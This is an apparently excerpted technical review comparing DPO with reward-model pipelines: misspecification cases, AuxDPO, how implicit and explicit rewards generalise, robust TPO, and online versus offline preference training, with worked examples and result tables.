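| Yes | No | The pipeline finds the best policy the network can express, but DPO may not |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum, but the pipeline may not |
| No | No | Either can win, but they tie if both networks can express the same rewards |

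For the second case, suppose the student's apology can be formal, chatty or an awkward mixture of the two. The reference policy writes each version a third of the time, and the policy has only one adjustable number, $t$. It writes the formal, chatty and awkward replies with probabilities proportional to

$$e^{t},\quad e^{-t},\quad 1.$$

A positive $t$ favours the formal reply and a negative $t$ the chatty one. The policy cannot make the awkward reply less likely without favouring one of the other two. In one of the constructions by Shi and colleagues, the two good replies each have a reward of 12 and the awkward one 0, with $\beta = 1$ and $t$ limited to between −2 and 2. The best values of $t$ are −2 and 2. At $t = 2$, the policy produces the formal reply 87% of the time and the awkward one 12% of the time, and scores 9.9 after the KL penalty, compared with 8.0 for the reference policy.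 A pipeline with an accurate reward model finds this policy.

DPO stays at $t = 0$. People prefer the formal reply to the awkward one, which pushes $t$ up, but they prefer the chatty reply to the awkward one just as strongly, which pushes it down. They are evenly split between the formal and chatty replies, so that comparison does not move $t$ away from 0. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO also returns to $t = 0$, even with new labels and a sampling scheme designed to make it follow the pipeline's objective. That scheme follows the objective closely only when the learned reward gaps are already nearly right and the true gaps are not too large.

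DPO does better when the limits are reversed. Suppose the policy can assign any probabilities to the three replies, but the reward model must always score the awkward reply at the average of the other two. If the true reward is 0 for the awkward reply and 1 for each of the others, the best-fitting reward model gives all three the same score. PPO then can't increase the reward by changing the policy, so the policy still produces the awkward reply a third of the time. With DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, the policy produces it about once in 44,000 replies.

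Some developers use reward models much smaller than their policies. Shi and colleagues cite a system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. However, a small reward model is misspecified only if the true reward is too complicated for it to represent, and they argue that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size.

When the reward model and the policy network have the same limitations, the pipeline and offline DPO fit the same reward and produce the same policy. Online DPO can then score higher than both. Suppose the rewards are 24, 12 and 0, and each network has a single parameter, $t$, still limited to 2. Offline DPO and the pipeline settle at about $t = 0.76$ and score 15.6, while online DPO reaches $t = 2$ and scores 20.3.

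The difference comes from the comparison between the chatty and awkward replies. The network can rank the chatty reply above the awkward one only by lowering $t$, which also ranks the formal reply, the best of the three, last. In the fixed dataset, this comparison always makes up a third of the pairs with two different replies. In online training, the policy writes the chatty reply less often as $t$ rises, so the comparison becomes rare and pushes $t$ down less.

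Online DPO receives new preference labels while the pipeline keeps its original reward model, so online DPO's win does not come from the same data. A pipeline that retrained its reward model on the new labels might do just as well.

If neither network can express the truth and their limits differ, a reward model that fits the labels worse than DPO does can lead to a better policy. Shi and colleagues construct a case with $\beta = 0.1$ in which the formal and chatty replies each have a true reward of 1 and the awkward reply has a true reward of 0. The reward model can express only one false reward, which ranks the formal reply first, the awkward one second and the chatty one last. DPO fits the labels better, but stays at $t = 0$ and scores 0.67. The pipeline optimises the false reward, moves to $t = 1$ and scores 0.73, because favouring the formal reply also makes the awkward one rarer.

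### A simple reward with a complicated policy

Limited data can separate the two methods even when both networks can express the truth. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy chooses each token before it has written the rest. To choose well, it has to take account of what is likely to follow. Shi and colleagues write this quantity as $q^*$. At the last token, it equals the reward of the whole response. At any earlier token $y_t$, it is

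$$q^*(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(q^*(s)/\beta\big)\Big],$$

where $s$ is the next token. The optimal policy multiplies each token's reference probability by $\exp(q^*/\beta)$ and rescales.

Suppose people care only whether the student apologises, so an email with an apology has a reward of 1 and any other email has a reward of 0, with $\beta = 1$. The reference policy apologises in 80% of emails that open with "Dear Professor" and 20% of those that open with "Hey". The greeting does not affect the reward, but $q^*$ is 0.87 for "Dear Professor" and 0.30 for "Hey", so the optimal policy raises the odds of the formal greeting by a factor of about 1.8. The reward model only has to detect an apology, while the policy also has to learn how often the reference policy apologises after each greeting.

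This second kind of knowledge concerns the reference policy as well as people's preferences. In the pipeline, PPO can learn it from samples, which need no human labels, whereas DPO has to learn it from the labelled pairs. The pipeline can therefore use its labels more efficiently, although it adds no information about preferences.

Shi and colleagues turn this into a theorem about responses with two tokens. They describe each token by $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward that the first token contributes directly. Statisticians call such a reward sparse. The value of what follows the first token depends on all $d$ features, so the policy has to learn a dense target. With $n$ comparisons, and ignoring constants, the average squared errors in the reward gaps are

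$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k \log d}{n}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}.$$

If only 10 of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 69, so DPO's error is about 14 times as large as the separate reward model's. Real rewards may well be sparse. Shi and colleagues cite work in which an effective reward model used only 4.2% to 7.5% of the features from a frozen language model.

The construction is very special, though:

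- In every response in the data, the second token is a copy of the first.
- Both methods start with the correct parameters for the second token, so they only have to learn those for the first.
- The features of the second token depend on the first in a way chosen to make the policy's target dense. In a simpler linear model that scores whole responses, the two methods need equally many comparisons.
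- The reward model's estimator looks for the best fit that uses at most $k$ features. Ordinary reward-model training imposes no such limit.

The last condition matters most. Searching for the best $k$ features is impractical when $d$ is large, so Shi and colleagues also analyse a faster estimator, which penalises large parameters. Its guaranteed error is $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which shrinks more slowly as data accumulate. But their lower limit on DPO's error, $d/n$, applies only when there are more than about $d^2$ comparisons, and the faster estimator's guaranteed error is then larger than $d/n$. With 1,000 features and 7 million comparisons, the figures are about 0.00001 for the slow estimator, 0.0001 for DPO and 0.003 for the fast one. The fast estimator may do better than its guarantee, but only the slow one has a proven advantage over DPO.

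The theorem does not extend directly to three or more tokens. Shi and colleagues expect the underlying problem to remain, because the formula for $q^*$ holds for responses of any length.

### Tests with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2-large, an old model with 774 million parameters, using PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that records which of two answers is better and which is safer. They used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer. They used online DPO instead of offline DPO and a more stable regression method instead of PPO, and ran each setting three times.

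The results matched the four cases. The pipeline beat online DPO when the reward model was perfect and the policy was weakened. Online DPO did better when the reward model was weakened and the policy was at full strength. It also did better when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an especially weak reward model. When both networks were at full strength, the pipeline's advantage grew as the researchers scaled up the rewards.

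Online DPO had an important advantage in these tests because its preference probabilities came directly from the true reward. When the reward model was weak, its errors affected only the pipeline. The experiment confirms that a bad reward model harms the policy trained on it, but it does not show that DPO learns more from a fixed set of human labels.

Shi and colleagues ran a fairer test of data efficiency, in which they trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from the same SFT model on the same 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. For both kinds of label, the reward model judged pairs better, and its advantage was clearest when data were scarce. This agrees with the theorem's prediction, but neither network used an estimator designed for sparse rewards, so sparsity may not be the reason for the advantage. They report that larger trials by other groups show broadly the same pattern.

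### Clean labels that make the policy worse

In the symmetrical example, DPO merely left the policy where it was. Gopalan and colleagues show that it can also lower the average reward, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. They start by rewriting what DPO minimises. Let $P^*$ be the true probability that people prefer one response to another, $P_\theta$ the probability that the implicit reward predicts, and $n_{y,y'}$ the number of times the dataset compares the two. Apart from a constant, the DPO loss is

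$$\sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(y \succ y') \,\|\, P_\theta(y \succ y')\big).$$

If the policy can match every probability, the sum reaches zero and the counts don't affect the result. Otherwise, DPO has to accept larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and it gives more weight to pairs with more comparisons.

Suppose the formal, chatty and awkward replies from the earlier example, with the same single number $t$ and the same uniform start, now have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the chatty reply is best. Nearly all the comparisons are between the formal and awkward replies, whose true reward gap is 1. DPO's implicit gap for this pair is $\beta t$, so with $\beta = 5$ it learns $t = 0.2$, which fits nearly all the data perfectly. But this also makes the formal reply more likely and the chatty one less likely, and the average reward falls from 2.00 to 1.94.

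Other datasets with equally accurate labels give quite different policies:

| Most common comparison | $t$ | Average true reward | Score after the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Formal and awkward | 0.20 | 1.94 | 1.87 |
| All three equally common | −0.09 | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| Formal and chatty | −0.10 | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| Chatty and awkward | −0.40 | 2.16 | 1.90 |
| Best possible $t$ | −0.11 | 2.04 | 2.02 |

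When most comparisons are between the chatty and awkward replies, DPO moves the policy in the right direction but too far, so the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward.

The reference policy in this example writes each reply a third of the time, so the global coverage constant is only 3 and coverage is not the problem. But the guarantee by Song and colleagues also requires an accurate implicit reward, and no value of $t$ makes it accurate. The failure also depends on the lopsided data. If the developer had sampled the pairs from the reference policy, the three comparisons would have been equally common, and DPO would have come close to the best policy.

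Reinforcement learning on the true reward moves $t$ the other way. From a uniform start, a small increase in $t$ raises the log-probability of the formal reply, lowers that of the chatty reply by the same amount and leaves that of the awkward one unchanged. Averaged over the three replies, the slope of the expected reward is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 0}{3} = -\frac{1}{3}.$$

The slope is negative, so a policy-gradient step lowers $t$. The reward of the awkward reply does not affect this step. DPO raises $t$ because its loss pushes the policy to match the gap between the formal and awkward replies. A separate reward model can give each reply its own score, so it can match all three gaps however lopsided the counts are, as long as enough comparisons connect the three replies. PPO can then use those scores to find the best $t$.

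### Adding free variables to DPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives DPO some of the separate reward model's freedom. It relies on many different rewards leading to the same policy step. In the example, the policy has one adjustable number, so it can respond only to the difference between the formal and chatty rewards. Adding 10 to both would not change the slope, and neither would any change to the awkward reply's reward.

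AuxDPO therefore adds an extra number, $\delta$, to each response's implicit reward during training. The $\delta$ values may take up any part of the reward that would not move the policy, but no other part. Here, that means the two good replies must share the same $\delta$. The procedure fits the labels in three steps:

1. The formal and chatty replies have the same $\delta$, so it cancels from their gap. The policy alone has to match that gap, which gives $2\beta t = -1$, or $t = -0.1$ at $\beta = 5$.
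2. The gap between the formal and awkward replies should be 1, but the policy contributes only −0.5. Setting $\delta$ for the good replies 1.5 higher than for the awkward one supplies the rest.
3. The gap between the chatty and awkward replies is then $0.5 + 1.5 = 2$, as it should be.

All three probabilities are now correct, so the counts no longer affect the answer, as long as the data connect all three replies. The result is close to the best possible value of −0.11. It differs slightly because AuxDPO approximates the best policy by assuming that training changes the reference policy only slightly. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a large enough $\beta$ makes this error as small as desired, but developers often use a $\beta$ of about 0.1.

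A language model has too many possible responses for the exact method. The practical version gives each of the $2n$ responses in a dataset of $n$ pairs its own $\delta$, and replaces the strict rule with a penalty:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w^i) - \hat r_\theta(y_l^i) + \delta_w^i - \delta_l^i\big) + \lambda \left\lVert \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\delta_w^i g_w^i + \delta_l^i g_l^i\big) \right\rVert^2.$$

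Here $g$ is the gradient of a response's log-probability under the reference policy. The penalty grows if the $\delta$ values together account for a part of the reward that would change the policy. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This version has a weakness that does not appear in the three-reply example. Large networks have far more parameters than most datasets have responses, so the gradients in the penalty may be linearly independent. In that case, the penalty is zero only if every $\delta$ is zero, and a very large $\lambda$ turns AuxDPO back into DPO. A smaller $\lambda$ allows nonzero $\delta$ values, but they no longer satisfy the condition that justified the method.

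Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO, IPO and DPOP, a version of DPO designed to stop the chosen response from becoming less likely. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, after training it either on UltraFeedback or on pairs of right and wrong answers to other MMLU-Pro questions:

| Method | Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro pairs |
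|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

A further test measured how often three models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, gave the correct or chosen response a higher score than an alternative. AuxDPO increased this rate the most in 11 of 12 settings. The exception was a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, for which IPO gained slightly more.

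The paper's tables include no results for a reward model followed by PPO, so we cannot tell from them whether AuxDPO closes the gap to the pipeline it was designed to imitate. Its gains could also come from something other than correcting misspecification, since the extra variables can account for part of a label and so reduce how much each pair changes the policy.

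## How well each reward judges new prompts and responses

A DPO policy can both write responses and judge them. Given a prompt and two responses from outside the training data, a program computes the implicit reward of each response and picks the response with the higher reward. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which this pick matches the label, with a tie counted as half. The pick can be correct even when the policy is still more likely to write the worse response, because the implicit reward measures only how far training has moved each response's probability.

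An explicit reward model's score is $u \cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden state after the last token and $u$ is a learned list of weights. The implicit reward is instead a sum over the tokens of the response:

$$\beta \sum_k \Big[\log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})\Big].$$

Each term in the implicit reward depends on the exact token at that position. If a writer replaces "sorry" with "apologetic", the explicit score changes only as much as the final hidden state does, while the implicit reward includes a different token's probability.

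### Familiar and unfamiliar data

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicitly trained reward model, using instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. In three of its five settings, the researchers trained both on one preference dataset (HH-RLHF, Arena or UltraFeedback), then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets, which mixed new prompts with new kinds of response.

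The other two settings used Gemma-2B and changed only the responses or only the prompts. To change the responses, the researchers kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 write new answers, which GPT-4 then compared. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The same group of people labelled both sets of summaries.

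On familiar data, the explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. Both got worse on unfamiliar data, but the explicit model was more accurate over 90% of the time. Across the five settings, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

The difference is consistent but fairly small. The training recipes also differed, with one pass over the data for the explicit model and two for DPO. The researchers tuned both recipes only on Gemma models trained on UltraFeedback, so the settings may have suited one method better than the other on the remaining datasets.

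### Why new wording misleads the implicit reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to the implicit reward's reliance on particular tokens. They adapt the earlier analysis of likelihood displacement but freeze the hidden states, so training can change only the weights $u$ in the explicit model and the token unembeddings in the policy.

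After one training step on a pair, the explicit score of any other response, with hidden state $\bar h$, changes by

$$\eta\, g\; \bar h \cdot (h_w - h_l),$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the weight that the loss gives to the pair. Only hidden states appear in this formula, so a response gains if the network represents it more like the chosen response than the rejected one.

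For example, a labeller comparing one-word replies to the professor prefers "Sorry", with hidden state (1, 0), to "Whatever", with hidden state (−1, 0). The new replies are "Apologies", at (0.9, 0.3), and "Tough", at (−0.8, 0.2). If $\eta g = 0.1$, training on the first pair raises the explicit score of "Apologies" by 0.18 and lowers that of "Tough" by 0.16, so the model ranks them correctly without having been trained on either word.

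The DPO step changes only the unembeddings of "Sorry" and "Whatever". The probabilities of "Apologies" and "Tough" may change, but by the same factor, so their implicit rewards remain equal. Razin and colleagues prove that, with one-token responses and frozen hidden states, this holds however long training continues, so the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%. The explicit reward model can do much better, but only if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones in the same way for new words as for old ones.

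With longer responses the implicit reward can do worse than guessing. Its change is then a sum over pairs of positions, one in the new response and one in a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two hidden states by a coefficient. For a new token $a$ and a training token $b$, with next-token distributions $p$ and $q$ in their respective contexts, the coefficient is

$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a=b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v).$$

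Suppose the policy follows "I feel" with "sorry" half the time and "apologetic" the other half. The coefficient is +0.5 if both tokens are "sorry" and −0.5 if one is "sorry" and the other "apologetic". The two probabilities sum to 1, so raising the reward for one word lowers it for the other.

A policy might be trained to prefer "I feel sorry" to "I was busy", then used to compare "I feel apologetic" with "I was swamped". If "busy" and "swamped" compete in the same way, and the contexts "I feel" and "I was" are unrelated, the final word lowers the reward of the apology and raises that of the excuse. The repeated words "feel" and "was" have the opposite effect, so the result depends partly on how much wording the new responses share with the training responses.

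### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

To test this prediction, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, marked agreement as preferred, and trained both kinds of reward model from each of four small language models. Training could change the whole network, unlike in the theory.

The explicit reward models and the implicit rewards were both 100% accurate on the original wording, including for statements they had not seen. On paraphrased responses, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit rewards scored about 2%, so they almost always preferred the wrong answer, even for familiar prompts. The implicit rewards generalised to new prompts only when the wording of the responses was familiar. Every statement used the same eight responses, which made it unusually easy to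 rely on exact words, so the size of this failure is weak evidence of how implicit rewards perform on ordinary datasets.

The gap was smaller in a more realistic test with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained judges on UltraFeedback, then tested them on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and on mathematics and code. In a second version, they trained the judges on RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. They then used another set of mathematics pairs to test a change in wording, and chat and code to test a change in subject.

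| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward model scores higher than the implicit reward when the wording changes, but not when the subject does. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward scored about 10 points higher on mathematics and code. The last row is less informative because both scored close to chance. Razin and colleagues have no full explanation for the implicit reward's advantage on new subjects, and they expect factors besides wording to affect how each reward generalises.

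These results partly conflict with *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, which found that implicit and explicit reward models did equally well on familiar data but that explicit ones were consistently better elsewhere. Some of the disagreement may come from how "unfamiliar" is defined. That paper tested on chat, instruction-following and summaries, where switching datasets may be more like changing the wording than switching from chat to mathematics is. Razin and colleagues likewise suggest that even the held-out UltraFeedback pairs are closer to a change of wording, because they resemble the training pairs in meaning but use different words. The definition doesn't explain why *On the Limited Generalization Capability* found no gap on familiar data, but the models and training settings also differed, and either could be responsible.

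Further tests support the explanation based on tokens. Explicit models that also used hidden states from the middle of the response still outperformed the implicit reward, and so did ordinary explicit models when the implicit reward left out the reference policy. Razin and colleagues also tried a judge with no separate scoring layer, which reads the response, answers whether it is good, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. This score is a token probability, but it depends on the judged response mainly through hidden states. The judge was also more robust to new wording than the implicit reward.

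### Judging without being able to write

The gap might also arise because a DPO policy has to learn to write answers as well as score them. This could make its implicit reward less accurate if writing a correct answer is harder than checking one.

Razin and colleagues prove that judging well doesn't require writing well. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of correct answers to a prompt. An implicit reward can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one even if

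$$\pi(\mathcal{C} \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{C} \mid x)\, \exp(\delta/\beta).$$

With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor on the right is about 22,000. If the reference policy generates a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, a policy that ranks responses perfectly may still generate one only once in 45 million.

The proof multiplies the reference probability of each correct answer by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. This gives the optimal policy when correct answers have a reward of $\delta$ and all others have a reward of 0. So even a policy that DPO has trained perfectly may almost never produce a correct answer, although its implicit reward scores every correct answer above every incorrect one.

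Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no one knows an efficient way to find a valid one in general. The researchers trained an implicit and an explicit reward model, both based on Pythia-1B, on pairs of valid and invalid routes. On test pairs, the implicit model was 99.3% accurate and the explicit model 98.0%, yet the implicit model didn't write a single valid route when used to generate them.

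The theorem proves that such a policy exists but doesn't establish how many comparisons DPO needs to find it. In the experiment, DPO did find one, but only on a single artificial task. Together they are good evidence that an implicit reward can judge responses accurately even when good responses are hard to write.

Razin and colleagues leave open Swamy and colleagues' main claim, that an easily learned reward helps the pipeline find a better policy. They accept that the difference in difficulty may help explain why policies trained by the two methods perform differently. But the explicit model's higher accuracy, which Swamy and colleagues also observed on summaries, supports that claim less strongly now that the implicit model's reliance on tokens offers another explanation.

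### Shifts after deployment

A held-out test set contains only the changes its designers thought to include. After deployment, the mix of users, their prompts and their preferences may all change. An email assistant trained mostly on students' comparisons may later serve mainly university staff, who prefer more formal replies. Users may also disagree with one another more than the training labels showed.

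Distributionally robust optimisation tries to prepare for such changes during training. The developer specifies a set of possible shifts, and training minimises the loss under the worst of them instead of the average loss on the original data. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, apply this to DPO with separate protection for user groups, prompts and preferences. For groups $g$ with weights $\omega_g$, they solve

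$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\omega} \; \sum_g \omega_g \max_{Q_g} \mathbb{E}_{Q_g}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\big],$$

where $Q_g$ ranges over altered versions of the data from group $g$. A separate limit, or radius, restricts how far the group weights, the prompts and the labels may move.

The group radius limits how much weight can move between groups. If 90% of the data comes from students and 10% from staff, a radius of 0.2 lets the staff's share rise to 30%. If the loss is 0.3 for students and 0.7 for staff, the ordinary average is 0.34 but the worst case is 0.42, so training gives the staff data more weight.

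For prompts, Jian and Yang change the network's numerical representation of the prompt's tokens in the direction that most increases the loss, with a penalty to keep the change small. This might imitate a synonym or a slightly different phrasing, but it is hard to see how it would imitate a question about a new subject.

The protection for preferences has an exact formula. Let $M$ be the implicit reward gap in favour of the chosen response, and suppose up to a fraction $\rho$ of people would now pick the other response. Reversing a label adds exactly $M$ to the loss, because $\log(1+e^{M}) - \log(1+e^{-M}) = M$. The worst case therefore gives

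$$\log(1+e^{-M}) + \rho \max(M, 0).$$

Ordinary DPO can always reduce its loss on a pair by widening the gap, but this loss is lowest when the gap is $M = \log\big((1-\rho)/\rho\big)$. With $\rho = 0.1$ the target is $\log 9$, or about 2.2, the same gap that DPO would learn if nine people in ten preferred the polite email. With $\rho = 0.5$ the target is zero, and the policy learns no preference. The method can therefore make the policy less confident about its labels, but it can't prepare the policy for new guidelines that reverse most of them.

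Jian and Yang leave the response pairs unchanged, because an offline dataset fixes them in advance. Their method therefore includes nothing specifically to handle reworded responses, where Razin and colleagues found the implicit reward weakest.

### Results and cost of the robust method

The main test used short social-media texts that express emotions. Jian and Yang had a small model complete the first few tokens of each text, and an emotion classifier scored the completions. In training, the preferred completion was the one with the higher weighted score, with a weight of 80% on fear and 20% on anger. They then tested four shifts:

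- groups that were uneven in training became equally common;
- a synonym replaced at most one word in each prompt;
- the weights on fear and anger swapped;
- all three changes happened together.

The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over three runs. Average accuracy covers all test pairs, and worst-group accuracy covers the group where the judge did worst.

| Test data | DPO average | TPO average | DPO worst group | TPO worst group |
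|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 86.9% | 87.0% | 77.8% | 85.1% |
| Groups | 81.8% | 84.6% | 76.2% | 81.7% |
| Prompts | 83.2% | 85.5% | 77.0% | 82.6% |
| Preferences | 82.9% | 85.4% | 78.2% | 82.3% |
| All three | 82.6% | 85.3% | 76.4% | 79.9% |

TPO improved average accuracy by two to three points under every shift, and usually improved the worst group's accuracy by more. WDPO, a simpler method that guards against shifts in the data as a whole, achieved much of this gain. With all three changes, it averaged 84.2%, compared with 84.4% for TPO's prompt protection alone.

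The shifts were also mild. Ordinary DPO lost only about four points when the weights on fear and anger swapped, so the two criteria probably still agreed on most of the test pairs. A reversal of people's actual preferences would be a much harder test.

Jian and Yang prove that the trained parameters approach the best ones for their robust objective as the amount of data grows. Their bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons from that group. The proof assumes a much simpler policy than a neural network and doesn't cover shifts outside the chosen set.

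TPO also requires more computation and setup. Every update needs an extra gradient calculation to find the harmful change to each prompt. DPO can compute the reference policy's log-probabilities once and store them, but TPO has to recompute them because the prompts keep changing. The developer also needs group labels, or clusters to stand in for them, and has to choose the three radii and several other settings. The search ranges for the emotion test contained 640 combinations.

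### A good judge can be a poor writer

Most of TPO's results, and nearly all the comparisons between implicit and explicit rewards, measure how well a reward judges responses. Accuracy shows whether a reward ranks two given responses correctly, but a policy's output depends on how it distributes probability over all possible responses. Both trained policies in the earlier one-pair example would judge that pair correctly, but one of them usually writes a response that invents a death in the family.

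Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the reward gaps, which affects how far the policy moves. Razin and colleagues found the two kinds of reward almost equally accurate on familiar mathematics problems, but the explicit model's average gap was 1.60 standard deviations of its scores, and the implicit reward's was 1.38. They cite earlier proofs that reinforcement learning progresses slowly when a policy's responses all receive similar scores.

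Where the errors fall also matters, because a policy can learn to exploit even a few mistakes if they all favour one kind of response.

Measuring what a policy writes requires sampling new responses from it. Jian and Yang did this on a smaller scale, training Llama models on UltraFeedback prompts and testing them on six general benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best of the three reported preference radii raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions, from 75.4 to 79.6. Scores on the other five changed by at most 1.2 points. Because these benchmarks test general ability, they don't show whether users with different preferences would like the answers.

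*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* tests more directly whether a reward that judges responses better also trains a model to write better ones. The researchers trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on new prompts, using either the implicit or the explicit reward to label new responses. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with explicit labels, but only to 11.1% with implicit ones. The explicit reward, which judged responses better, also produced the better model, although the comparison covered one small model and one benchmark.

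## Mismatch between the preference data and the model in training

In the iterative runs with Gemma, the model trained on its own responses. Most public preference datasets contain responses from other models. Suppose a small model writes emails that often omit which assignment is late, and a developer trains it on pairs of emails from a much stronger model. Both emails in a pair are fluent and name the assignment, but one is slightly warmer. The preference label can't correct the small model's omission because neither email contains it.

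Even pairs that the model wrote itself become less representative of its outputs as training changes it. For example, if the model starts writing three-paragraph apologies during training, the dataset will contain no examples of them.

Before training starts, the preference data may already be mismatched with the model because the responses came from a different source. SFT on those responses can reduce this mismatch, and Rafailov and colleagues recommended it for that reason. The data also becomes stale as training changes the model. SFT doesn't fix this problem, which requires collecting newer responses.

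### Closing the gap on a safety dataset

Xu and colleagues tried both remedies on SafeRLHF, a dataset that records for each pair which response is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each one is safe at all. They preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The starting model was Llama-2-7B after SFT on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Evaluation models released with the dataset's code scored the results, with helpfulness measured relative to another released model:

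| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
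| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after further SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The further SFT raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points, which Xu and colleagues attribute to a smaller distribution shift. But SFT on safe responses also teaches safety directly. Elsewhere the paper lists an SFT version of Llama-2-7B with a safety rate of 52.1%. If that is the model after the further SFT, SFT alone added 10.5 points and DPO added another 19.7. DPO added only 13.8 points to the Alpaca model, so a closer match between the preference data and the model may also have helped.

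In iterative DPO, the model produced by the further SFT wrote new responses, a learned reward model labelled them, and each round's trained model became the reference policy for the next. The safety rate reached 99.7% after two rounds. Most of this gain didn't require new responses, since filtering the fixed dataset gave 95.8%, which was higher than the rate after the first round of iterative DPO.

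Iterative DPO's helpfulness improved very little from round to round and stayed far below PPO's. In the fixed dataset, only pairs of two safe responses are labelled for helpfulness, and removing them lowered DPO's helpfulness score by more than five points. The experiment is therefore evidence that training on new responses reduces unsafe answers, but not that it lets DPO match PPO overall.

### The same loss online and offline

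DPO and PPO differ in more than their data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of new responses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated it by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. They compared the two on four public datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, conversations from Chat Arena, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

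The experiment used a "golden" judge, an approach taken from Gao and colleagues' work on over-optimisation. For each dataset, a preference model with 11 billion parameters was trained as the judge and used to relabel the pairs. Offline training fitted the policy directly to these labels. Online training fitted a smaller preference model to the same labels, then used that model to judge new pairs written by the policy, with no additional labels from the golden judge.

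The golden judge was also used for evaluation, comparing each policy's responses with those of a strong fixed opponent, a policy trained online against the same judge. Tang and colleagues plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the SFT model, since a policy that has moved further from that model has had more opportunity both to improve and to over-optimise. They tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training, so the tuning favoured offline training.

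With both online and offline training, the win rate rose with the KL divergence and then fell. Online training generally gave a higher win rate at the same divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference between the peaks was larger on the summary and helpfulness datasets than on the other two.

The policies and the smaller preference models were T5X models, mostly with 770 million parameters. Tang and colleagues didn't use PPO in any of the runs because it is designed for samples from the current policy and has no obvious offline version. They expect some of the findings to carry over to other algorithms, but the experiments don't test this.

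### Old pairs in a new order

Online training might outperform offline training because it covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with its label, and trained another copy of the SFT model on them. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run, apart from small numerical differences between computers. Training on them in random order gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to online training.

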